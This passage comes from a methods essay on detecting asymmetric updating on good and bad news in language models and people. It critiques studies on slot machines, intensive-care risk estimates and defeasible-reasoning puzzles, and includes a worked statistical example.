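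A term for contradiction would also help, but its sign has to be estimated from the data. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* found that models discounted weak later evidence when it contradicted stronger early signals, which is the opposite of the overreaction in this example.

### Separating several distortions

*Belief Bias Identification* gets more information from each judgment by also asking people how certain they are. Its 88 participants estimated the percentage of red balls in an urn and stated their uncertainty, once after one to three draws and again after three to seven more. Each estimate and its uncertainty together define a beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of red and blue balls. A Bayesian who sees four more red balls and one more blue adds four to the red count and one to the blue.

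Each judgment therefore gives two equations. Suppose a participant multiplies new evidence by g and also adds an amount h to both counts because the evidence confirms an earlier belief. The red count rises by 4g + h and the blue count by g + h. The difference between the two increases is 3g, so the experimenter can solve for g and then h. A single probability would give only one equation for both unknowns, so the experimenter would need more varied evidence to separate them.

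In half of the 30 tasks, participants earned a cent for each red ball in the urn, which made red good news. The other half were neutral controls. The paper fitted eight versions of its regression to each person, with and without terms for preferences, confirmation and streaks. It defined a streak as three balls of one colour at the end of the second set of draws. Adding one more group of terms removed 28.6% of the findings of optimism, 25.7% of those of pessimism and 32.5% of those of general overreaction to evidence, but only 7.2% of the findings that people read too much into streaks. Streak terms removed the most findings in each of the first three categories.

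This is direct evidence that an effect of order can be mistaken for an effect of preference when the analysis leaves out order. The lost findings were not necessarily all false, though. Adding terms also makes each estimate less precise, and some significant preference effect remained in just over half of the lost cases of optimism and pessimism. With 30 tasks per person and up to twelve tests, some classifications are bound to be wrong whichever version of the analysis is used.

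For a language model, the question would have to be about a proportion, such as the share of similar proposals that succeed. The model's stated uncertainty would also have to predict how much new evidence changes its answer. The results of Li and colleagues suggest checking this first.

### What balanced orders leave in the estimate

The starting belief can create an asymmetry even with a single report, when order can't matter. Suppose a model has γ = 0.8, no valence effect and a starting belief of 80%. Its log odds fade from 1.386 to 1.109 as it reads the report, a loss of 0.277. A favourable report therefore changes them by 0.693 − 0.277 = +0.416, and an unfavourable one by −0.693 − 0.277 = −0.970, so bad news seems to weigh 2.3 times as much as good. With a starting belief of 20%, the sizes of the two changes swap. Running both starting beliefs and comparing mirror-image cases, as Barron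 did, removes the artefact, and so does fitting a separate coefficient for the prior.

Ceilings have a similar effect. A model that already answers 100% can't respond to good news at all. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had models judge everyday hypotheses before and after one sentence that made them more likely or less likely. Averaging the movements in the expected directions gives

$$\tfrac12\big[(p_{\text{up}}-p_0)+(p_0-p_{\text{down}})\big]=\tfrac12\,(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})$$

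The prior p₀ cancels when the upward and downward movements are added, so their sum, p_up − p_down, is a good measure of how responsive a model is. But the asymmetry is the difference between the two movements, p_up + p_down − 2p₀, which doubles any error in the prior.

Zeng and Zhang corrected for the limited room estimates have to move by dividing each rise by the distance to 100% and each fall by the distance to 0%. For subtle evidence, worsening news moved estimates 4.8 points more than improving news before the correction, but slightly less after it. Yet an unbiased Bayesian can show the same reversal. From a starting risk of 20%, a report that doubles the odds raises the estimate by 13.3 points, or 17% of the room above, while a report that halves the odds lowers it by 8.9 points, or 44% of the room below. The result for strong evidence is harder to dismiss, because the corrected gap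 towards worsening news was largest among patients with the lowest starting risk. If that risk was below 50%, the correction by itself would favour improving news.

Log odds need no correction for room to move, but they are infinite at 0 and 100%. Coutts dropped such answers, about 6% of the sample, and checked the results by replacing them with 1% and 99%. The choice of replacement affects the results, since entering 100% as 99.9% instead of 99% adds 2.3 to the log odds, more than three reports should. It's better to design the task so that correct answers stay away from the ends. For example, four reports in the same direction should move an answer from 50% only to 94%. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, which reduced the share of answers at the ends by 7 to 39 percentage points but made some models' answers respond much less to the evidence.

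Rounding causes little error near 50% but much more near 0% or 100%. If a model answers in multiples of 5, "50%" covers a range of 0.2 in log odds, while "95%" covers 1.15. A Bayesian who starts at 80% might move to 88.9% after good news or 66.7% after equally strong bad news. Rounding these to 90% and 65% gives log-odds changes of +0.81 and −0.77, which creates a small false good-news effect. Varying the starting beliefs makes the estimate depend less on the rounding error at any one of them.

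As with complementary orders, the experimenter has to convert repeated answers to one prompt to log odds before averaging them. If reading reports makes a model's answers more variable without changing their average log odds, averaging the probabilities instead gives a result closer to 50%. A model that started at 80% then appears to have lowered its estimate, as if it had received bad news.

### How uncertain the estimate is

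Running a prompt fifty times shows how much the model's answers vary, but it doesn't provide fifty independent tests of the valence effect, because every run uses the same proposal and texts, including any odd wording in them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats all the answers to a question and its paraphrases as a single cluster. In one analysis, this reduced 670 judged answers to 52 clusters.

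The cost of ignoring this can be large. Imagine 20 proposals with ten runs each. The true asymmetry, in log odds, varies between proposals with a standard deviation of 0.3, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{20}+\frac{0.4^2}{200}}=0.073$$

Treating the 200 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.035, less than half as large. Adding new proposals shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second, so even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 0.067.

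*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a general formula for this loss. With n answers per cluster and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an average is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be for independent answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error, which estimates the dependence from the data by adding up the products of deviations within each cluster. A bootstrap can also account for the dependence if it resamples whole clusters instead of single answers, as the Python library in *evalci* (2026) does. For the proposal experiment, that means drawing proposals with replacement and keeping all the orders, roles and runs of each one together.

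Sometimes the data cluster in two ways, for instance when the same report texts appear with many proposals. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) similarly used the same 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 invented biographies, and clustered standard errors by both question and biography. Clustering changes the standard errors but not the estimates. Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 as a usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8 to 12% of the time. An experimenter who wants to generalize across language models as well as proposals has to count models as clusters too, and few studies include 50 models.

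A *randomization test* is useful with few clusters. If the author's stake makes no difference, the labels "author" and "assessor" are interchangeable within each proposal, so the difference between them is equally likely to be positive or negative. The experimenter flips the signs of these differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The flips have to apply to whole proposals, because flipping single runs would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

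### A worked example

The following invented data cover six proposals. A model read two favourable and two unfavourable reports on each proposal in two complementary orders, both as the proposal's author and as a neutral assessor. The prompt stated a prior of 50%. Each entry is the log odds averaged over ten runs, and the last column is the author's average over the two orders minus the assessor's.

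| Proposal | Author, − − + + | Author, + + − − | Assessor, − − + + | Assessor, + + − − | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.20 |

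An experimenter who had run only the author whose favourable reports came last would divide 0.80 by 2 × 0.693 = 1.386. The resulting asymmetry estimate α − β would be 0.58, so good news would seem to have a large advantage.

We can adjust for position by regressing the author's log odds on a variable that is +1 for − − + + and −1 for + + − −. The coefficient, which is the order effect, is 0.45, and the intercept is 0.35. The asymmetry estimate falls to 0.35/1.386 = 0.25, so more than half of the apparent good-news effect came from putting the good news last.

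The assessor's intercept is 0.15, an asymmetry of 0.11, even though the assessor has no reason to prefer success. It may come from the wording of the reports or from a general lean towards "succeeds". Subtracting this intercept leaves 0.20 in log odds (an asymmetry of 0.14) associated with the author's role, a quarter of the first estimate.

The table summarizes 240 runs, but they cover only six proposals. The signs of six differences can be combined in 64 ways, and four of these give an average at least 0.20 from zero, so the randomization test gives p = 0.06. A conventional 95% interval for the asymmetry, based on the six differences, runs from 0.04 to 0.25. It excludes zero, but with so few proposals it relies heavily on the differences being normally distributed. The sensible next step is to write more proposals.

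The 0.20 is a difference between two intercepts, so running more proposals won't settle whether it is a valence effect. If playing the author raises the model's starting belief from 50% to 55%, that alone adds 0.20 to the log odds. Running both roles with four neutral reports would help separate the two explanations. A higher starting belief should still leave the author's log odds above the assessor's, though by less than 0.20 if its influence fades, while a pure valence effect should produce no gap.

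## Checking published claims of asymmetric updating

To judge a published asymmetry, it helps to ask who or what set the order of the signals, whether both kinds of signal appeared in equally influential positions, whether there was a neutral control, and what explanation remains. The table answers the first three questions for one study of people and three of language models. The only study new to this section is *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), which tested whether nine language models resist evidence against their current answer.

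| Study | What set the order | Equal positions for both kinds of signal? | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coutts | Random draws | No, but the imbalance should be similar with and without a prize | The same events without a prize |
| Schubert and colleagues | The model's own choices and random payouts | No | None, though someone else made some of the plays |
| Zeng and Zhang | The researchers, who gave one new piece of evidence per prompt | Yes | Prompts without new information, but no task in which neither outcome was bad |
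| Sadhu and colleagues | The program that generated the puzzles | Not matched turn by turn | Invented words throughout, so neither answer was good news |

### The same asymmetry without a stake

Coutts had 326 participants at New York University judge the chances of four events. Two were unlikely results of virtual dice rolls. Another was that the participant had guessed the temperature in New York on a certain day to within 5 °F. The last was that the participant had scored in the top 15% on a short maths and English quiz, although 30% of participants judged a stranger's score instead. Before each event, participants drew a token from a bag to determine whether they would be paid $80 or nothing if the event had occurred.

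After giving a starting probability, participants received three signals and gave a new probability after each. For each signal, the computer randomly picked one of three cartoon gremlins, two of whom always told the truth and one of whom always lied. The gremlin said either that the event had occurred (an affirmative signal) or that it hadn't (a negative signal). Because the events were unlikely, 63% of the signals were negative.

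The next table gives the weights from Grether's regression for each event, where 1 is the correct weight.

| Event | Affirmative signals | Negative signals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, easier version | 0.48 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| Dice, harder version | 0.40 | 0.89 | −0.48 |
| Temperature | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Own quiz score | 0.59 | 0.83 | −0.24 |
| Stranger's quiz score | 0.71 | 0.73 | −0.02 |

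Coutts found even larger asymmetries with dice rolls, which have nothing to do with ability, than with quiz scores, so people's reactions to news about themselves don't explain the asymmetry. With the quiz alone, the natural conclusion would have been that people give bad news about themselves more weight than good news, since the asymmetry almost disappears when the score is a stranger's. The $80 prize didn't explain the asymmetry either, since having a financial or personal stake changed it by only about 0.05 over all events (p = 0.55).

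This is a good argument against a motivational reading, because chance decided who could win the prize. Any general tendency to overweight late signals, or to favour the answer "no", should affect both groups about equally. But it doesn't prove that a stake has no effect. The 95% interval implied by the p-value runs from about −0.11 to 0.20, and a shift of 0.20 towards good news would be as large as the overall asymmetry Coutts found.

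The mix of signals mattered more, perhaps because people gave less weight to a third signal that contradicted both earlier ones. Among people who received one affirmative and two negative signals, the third signal's weight was 0.31 if it was affirmative and 0.97 if it was negative. Among those who received two affirmative signals and one negative, it was 0.86 if affirmative and 0.56 if negative. In each group, the lower weight is for the signal that differed from the other two.

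The excess of negative signals made runs of negative signals more common, and therefore explains part of the overall asymmetry, but probably not all of it. The two groups received opposite mixes of positive and negative signals, and their asymmetries of −0.66 and +0.31 average −0.18, which still favours negative signals.

Coutts also compared people whose first two signals were one negative and one affirmative, received in opposite orders. The asymmetry in their response to the third signal was −0.317 when the negative signal came first and −0.006 when the affirmative signal came first. The two groups' beliefs just before the third signal didn't differ significantly, so discounting of old evidence can't easily explain the difference. The first signal may have changed how people read later ones. But by a rough calculation the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due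 to chance, although Coutts reports further checks that point the same way.

Rao and Eil, in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), reached a different conclusion about self-image. Their participants received information about their own intelligence or beauty. Responses to good news were close to Bayes' rule, while responses to bad news were less predictable and didn't reflect its strength. People who got bad news also tended to avoid further information. In a neutral control, the direction of a signal made no difference.

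An excess of one kind of signal doesn't explain this result. According to Coutts, participants learned whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen person, which produced a reasonable balance of good and bad news. But people near the top would have received mostly good news and people near the bottom mostly bad, so comparing responses to good and bad news partly means comparing different people. The neutral control makes differences between these people a less likely explanation, provided it had the same structure and similar starting beliefs. Coutts points out that such a match is hard to achieve, because people usually start with higher estimates for themselves than for others.

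The evidence against an effect of money is fairly strong, since Barron's experiment in *Belief updating* also found none. The evidence on self-image is less settled, because Coutts's review of earlier work on ability and beauty includes findings of a good-news bias, a bad-news bias and no bias. Before applying this work to a language model, a researcher would have to show that the model has something like a self-image to protect.

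### Learning rates inferred from choices

Schubert and colleagues provide an early result for a language model, and a striking one. Claude 1.3 had fitted learning rates of 0.87 for pleasant surprises and 0.10 for unpleasant ones. These rates come from the *Rescorla–Wagner model*, a standard account of learning from rewards. It gives each option a value V, the reward that the learner expects from it. When the option pays r, the value moves part of the way towards r:

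$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha\,(r_t-V_t)=(1-\alpha)V_t+\alpha r_t$$

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1, and r − V is the surprise. The learner then chooses option a with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa V(a)}$, where κ determines how strongly it favours the better option. The researchers looked for the values of α and κ that best predicted Claude's choices, and never asked Claude for its beliefs.

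This model gives more weight to recent results. A result that came k plays before the last one has weight α(1−α)ᵏ, so with α = 0.5 the last result counts for 50%, the one before it for 25% and the one before that for 12.5%. A Bayesian estimating a fixed chance of winning would weigh all results equally. The version with separate learning rates for positive and negative surprises also gives more weight to recent results. If a language model weights results by position in some other way, the two fitted rates may differ only because unequal rates bring the formula closest to the language model's choices.

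In the main experiment, Claude made 96 visits to four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. Each machine had either a 25% or a 75% chance of paying out. Every prompt listed all the earlier results, and the researchers ran the experiment 50 times. They compared the one-rate and two-rate models, penalizing the two-rate model for its extra parameter, and the two-rate model had an average probability of 93%.

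Suppose a loss counts as 0, a win counts as 1 and every machine starts at a value of 0.5. With learning rates of 0.87 for wins and 0.10 for losses, one win raises a machine's value to 0.94. It then takes six losses in a row to bring that value below that of an untried machine. A player with these rates who wins once keeps playing the same machine through a long run of losses.

A player with no asymmetry can behave the same way out of habit. With a single learning rate of 0.3, a win followed by a loss leaves a machine's value at 0.46, so the player should lean towards an untried machine at 0.5. A tendency to repeat earlier choices can outweigh that difference. Researchers represent the habit with a score C, which rises when the learner chooses an option and fades when it doesn't, and make the probability of choosing option a proportional to

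$$e^{\kappa V(a)+\varphi C(a)}$$

where φ is the strength of the habit. Sugawara and Katahira recommend a hybrid model, which contains both this habit and two learning rates, and showed in simulations that it can identify which process produced the choices. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* likewise fits the asymmetric model, the habit model and the hybrid to the same human choices. None of the models that Schubert and colleagues fitted has a habit term, so part or all of the gap between 0.87 and 0.10 could be repetition.

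The order of results is also a problem, because Claude's choices determined it. The Rescorla–Wagner formula changes only the value of the machine just played. If Claude gave less weight to results far back in the list, a loss on a machine it had abandoned would lose influence while it played the other one, and it would return sooner than the formula predicts. The formula can fit those early returns with a low learning rate for losses. Wins would lose influence less often, because Claude tended to keep playing a winning machine and so added fresh results.

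The best reply to these objections is that the asymmetry disappeared when another player made the choice. In another experiment, half of the blocks contained only Claude's plays, and the other half mixed 40 of Claude's plays with 40 that the prompt attributed to another player, who used both machines equally often. In the mixed blocks, the learning rates for Claude's plays were 0.35 for positive surprises and 0.08 for negative ones. For the other player's results, a model with a single rate did better than one with two, with an average probability of 77%. That comparison favours the simpler model unless the data clearly support the extra rate, so a small asymmetry could remain.

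Finding the asymmetry only for Claude's own plays is evidence against a simple position effect, because the two kinds of play alternated at random and so appeared in similar parts of the prompt. It is also evidence against a general tendency to notice wins more than losses. But it doesn't rule out habit, because a tendency to repeat one's own choices wouldn't favour a machine that someone else played, and so would produce the same result.

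Habit can also explain another of the study's results. When the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid, Claude seemed to learn more from bad news than good news about the machine it hadn't chosen. Schubert and colleagues call this confirmation bias, since both asymmetries favour the choice already made. But a player who sticks with machine A for any reason will appear to overweight good news about A and bad news about B. Experiments on people leave the same ambiguity. The human study in *linkpost choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* found the bias only after free choices, whether rewards were frequent or rare.

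Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers to earn as much as possible in these games and found the same pattern in the transformers' fitted learning rates. They conclude that asymmetric updating may be rational. But they also cite earlier work showing that agents trained this way come close to Bayes-optimal learning. Godara's simulated Bayesian learner treated wins and losses alike, yet the standard analysis made it look asymmetric. The same error in analysis may therefore explain the small transformers' apparent asymmetry.

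The study shows that Claude 1.3 responded differently to results depending on who had made the choice, but not whether its estimate of a machine's chances rose more after a win than it fell after a loss. In a more direct test, the experimenter would choose every play, present the results in complementary orders and ask the model for the chance of winning. The prompt could still describe the plays as the model's own in one condition and as another player's in the other. Claude 1.3 is also so old that the size of its learning rates is weak evidence about current models.

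### A fixed position with unequal evidence

Zeng and Zhang avoided most of these problems. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 4,545 pairs of consecutive snapshots from intensive-care patients' records. For each pair, they kept the earlier readings and the model's earlier assessment the same and changed only the new evidence about the patient's breathing. This evidence always appeared in the same place, so order can't explain any difference between the model's responses to good and bad news.

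The researchers created worsening and improving evidence at three strengths. A strong deterioration raised the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, lowered oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and increased the supply of extra oxygen by 4 litres a minute. A strong improvement made the opposite changes, within physiologically possible limits. The raw asymmetry in the next table is the rise in estimated risk after worsening evidence minus the fall after improving evidence. The adjusted version first divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction.

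| Strength | Rise after worsening | Fall after improving | Raw asymmetry | Adjusted asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.43 points | 11.66 points | 4.78 points | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.86 points | 18.72 points | 12.14 points | 0.061 |
| Strong | 45.21 points | 25.55 points | 19.65 points | 0.158 |

The estimates are precise, with a 95% interval of 17.9 to 21.4 points for the raw asymmetry with strong evidence. The researchers calculated this interval by resampling whole intensive-care stays to account for multiple snapshots from the same patient. The pattern wasn't due to a few extreme cases. With strong evidence and the adjustment for room, worsening had the larger effect in 67% of cases and improvement in 27%.

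The main weakness is that the evidence of improvement may not have been as strong as the evidence of deterioration. An oxygen saturation of 97% can fall by 7 points but can rise by only 3. A patient receiving 1 litre of extra oxygen a minute can need 4 litres more but can't need 4 litres less. Breathing rate has a similar problem, since 14 fewer breaths a minute would leave many patients breathing dangerously slowly. Wherever these limits applied, the improvement was smaller than the matching deterioration, so a perfect Bayesian should have responded less to it.

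The limits would matter most for large changes and for patients who were already fairly well. The results fit this, since the asymmetry grew with the strength of the evidence, and the adjusted figure for strong evidence was 0.324 among patients with the lowest earlier risk estimates, compared with 0.036 to 0.067 in the other three groups. The researchers could check this by repeating the analysis only for patients whose readings could move the full distance in either direction.

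Another weakness is that the model estimated the risk of needing a ventilator, so bad news for the patient always meant a higher number. An apparent bias towards bad news could therefore be a bias towards higher numbers. There is some reason to suspect this, because in the unaltered records Qwen3-8B's risk estimates were 9.5 points higher on average when the prompt included its previous assessment. The cause isn't a constant upward drift, since the estimate didn't change at all when the prompt said that there were no new measurements. But the model could still tend to round upwards whenever it works out a new figure.

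Asking the model to estimate the chance that the patient would *not* need a ventilator would separate the two explanations. If the model gives more weight to bad news, strong worsening evidence should lower this chance by about 45 points and improving evidence should raise it by about 26. If it simply raises numbers more readily than it lowers them, worsening evidence should lower the chance by about 26 points and improving evidence should raise it by about 45. The study's other outcome, whether the patient starts drugs that raise blood pressure, doesn't help, because a higher number is bad news there too, and the researchers didn't repeat the test of worsening and improving evidence with it.

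The experiment on prior beliefs held the current readings fixed and varied the earlier risk estimate. Each 10-point increase in the earlier estimate raised the new one by only 3.05 points on average, and by 2.89 points for the blood-pressure drugs. Ordinary records couldn't establish this effect, because a very sick patient tends to get a high estimate both times.

A belief that fades this much can create an asymmetry by itself, as in the earlier example of a single report, and adjusting for room to move doesn't remove it. Suppose a model starts at 20%, gives that belief a quarter of its proper weight in log odds, and then adds or subtracts 1.5 for the new evidence. It rises 56 points to 76% after evidence of worsening, but falls only 6 points to 14% after evidence of improvement. The adjusted asymmetry is 0.38, even though the model gives both kinds of evidence equal weight. Fading could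 therefore help explain the high figure for low-risk patients. But if the highest-risk group started above 50%, fading alone would make its asymmetry negative, and Zeng and Zhang found 0.067, so fading couldn't be the whole explanation.

The study therefore rules out order as an explanation, but not unequal evidence, fading beliefs or a preference for higher numbers. Even a real asymmetry towards deterioration might have nothing to do with wanting the patient to recover. A model may have learned caution from medical texts, since a missed deterioration is usually more dangerous than a false alarm.

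### Evidence for and against the current answer

Models may also treat evidence differently depending on whether it agrees with their current answer, which looks like a good-news bias if the favourable reports happen to support that answer. Sadhu and colleagues studied the effect of agreement in puzzles where no answer is more favourable than another. Each conversation begins with general rules about objects with invented names, such as that things with one property normally have a second. New facts then arrive one at a time, and some introduce exceptions that defeat a conclusion. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the conclusion holds.

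Their measure of confirmation bias covers turns right after the model has answered "yes", and equals its accuracy when the next fact supports the conclusion minus its accuracy when the next fact defeats it. In one family of puzzles, GPT-5.1 was right 97% of the time after supporting facts and 3.5% after defeating ones, a gap of 0.94. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.67, which fell to 0.01 when the model reasoned at length before answering.

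The gap is real, but "confirmation bias" is only one possible cause. The correct answer stays "yes" after a supporting fact and changes to "no" after a defeating one. A model that ignored every new fact and repeated its answer would score 100% after supporting facts and 0% after defeating ones, a gap of 1, without treating the two kinds of evidence differently. So would a model that always preferred the word "yes". To separate these explanations, the experimenter would also need conversations in which the model has answered "no" and a new fact makes "yes" correct again. Asking for probabilities would also help, because they can show whether supporting facts have any effect.

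Misunderstanding the facts doesn't seem to be the whole cause. In these puzzles, models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. When a fact defeated the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly called it weakening 95% of the time but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20% of the time.

This extra question affected the results. Normally, the model first said whether the conclusion held and then described the effect of the new fact. Sadhu and colleagues repeated the test on six models with the two questions swapped and the facts in the same order.

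| Model | Gap with the conclusion first | Gap with the effect first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-MoE | −0.007 | 0.259 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.224 | 0.305 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.597 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.670 | 0.816 |

Gemma-4-MoE appeared to have no bias with the usual question order. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that this order had hidden a bias. The table alone would equally support the conclusion that asking about the effect first created it. But the model also had a gap of 0.31 in a second family of puzzles, which asked only whether the conclusion held. That supports their interpretation, although those puzzles had a different structure. Running the first family with only the question about the conclusion would be a better test.

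The swap also changed the descriptions. Gemma-4-31B correctly identified weakening facts 97% of the time when it had already judged the conclusion, but 26% of the time when it hadn't. Some of its apparent understanding probably came from matching the answer it had just given. Experimenters who ask a model both to rate each signal and to state a probability should therefore vary the order of those questions separately from the order of the signals.

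### Evidence about the model itself

Experiments about slot machines, patients or invented objects are poor tests of self-image. The natural counterpart to Rao and Eil's work would give a model good and bad news about its own abilities. Kumaran's experiments with Gemma came closer, because the advice concerned an answer the model had given. But each question came with only one piece of advice, so there was no signal order to randomize. Gemma also overreacted to disagreement, which is the opposite of what a preference for being right would predict, although it stuck to its first answer when that answer was visible.

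In a fuller test, a model could receive two reports that its answer to a question was right and two that it was wrong, in all six orders, and then estimate the probability that the answer was right. The control would use the same reports about the same answer but attribute the answer to another model. Coutts's quiz results suggest adding a third condition about something impersonal, such as a dice roll with the same starting probability. Without it, a difference between "your answer" and "another model's answer" could be mistaken for self-regard even if the same asymmetry would have appeared with dice.
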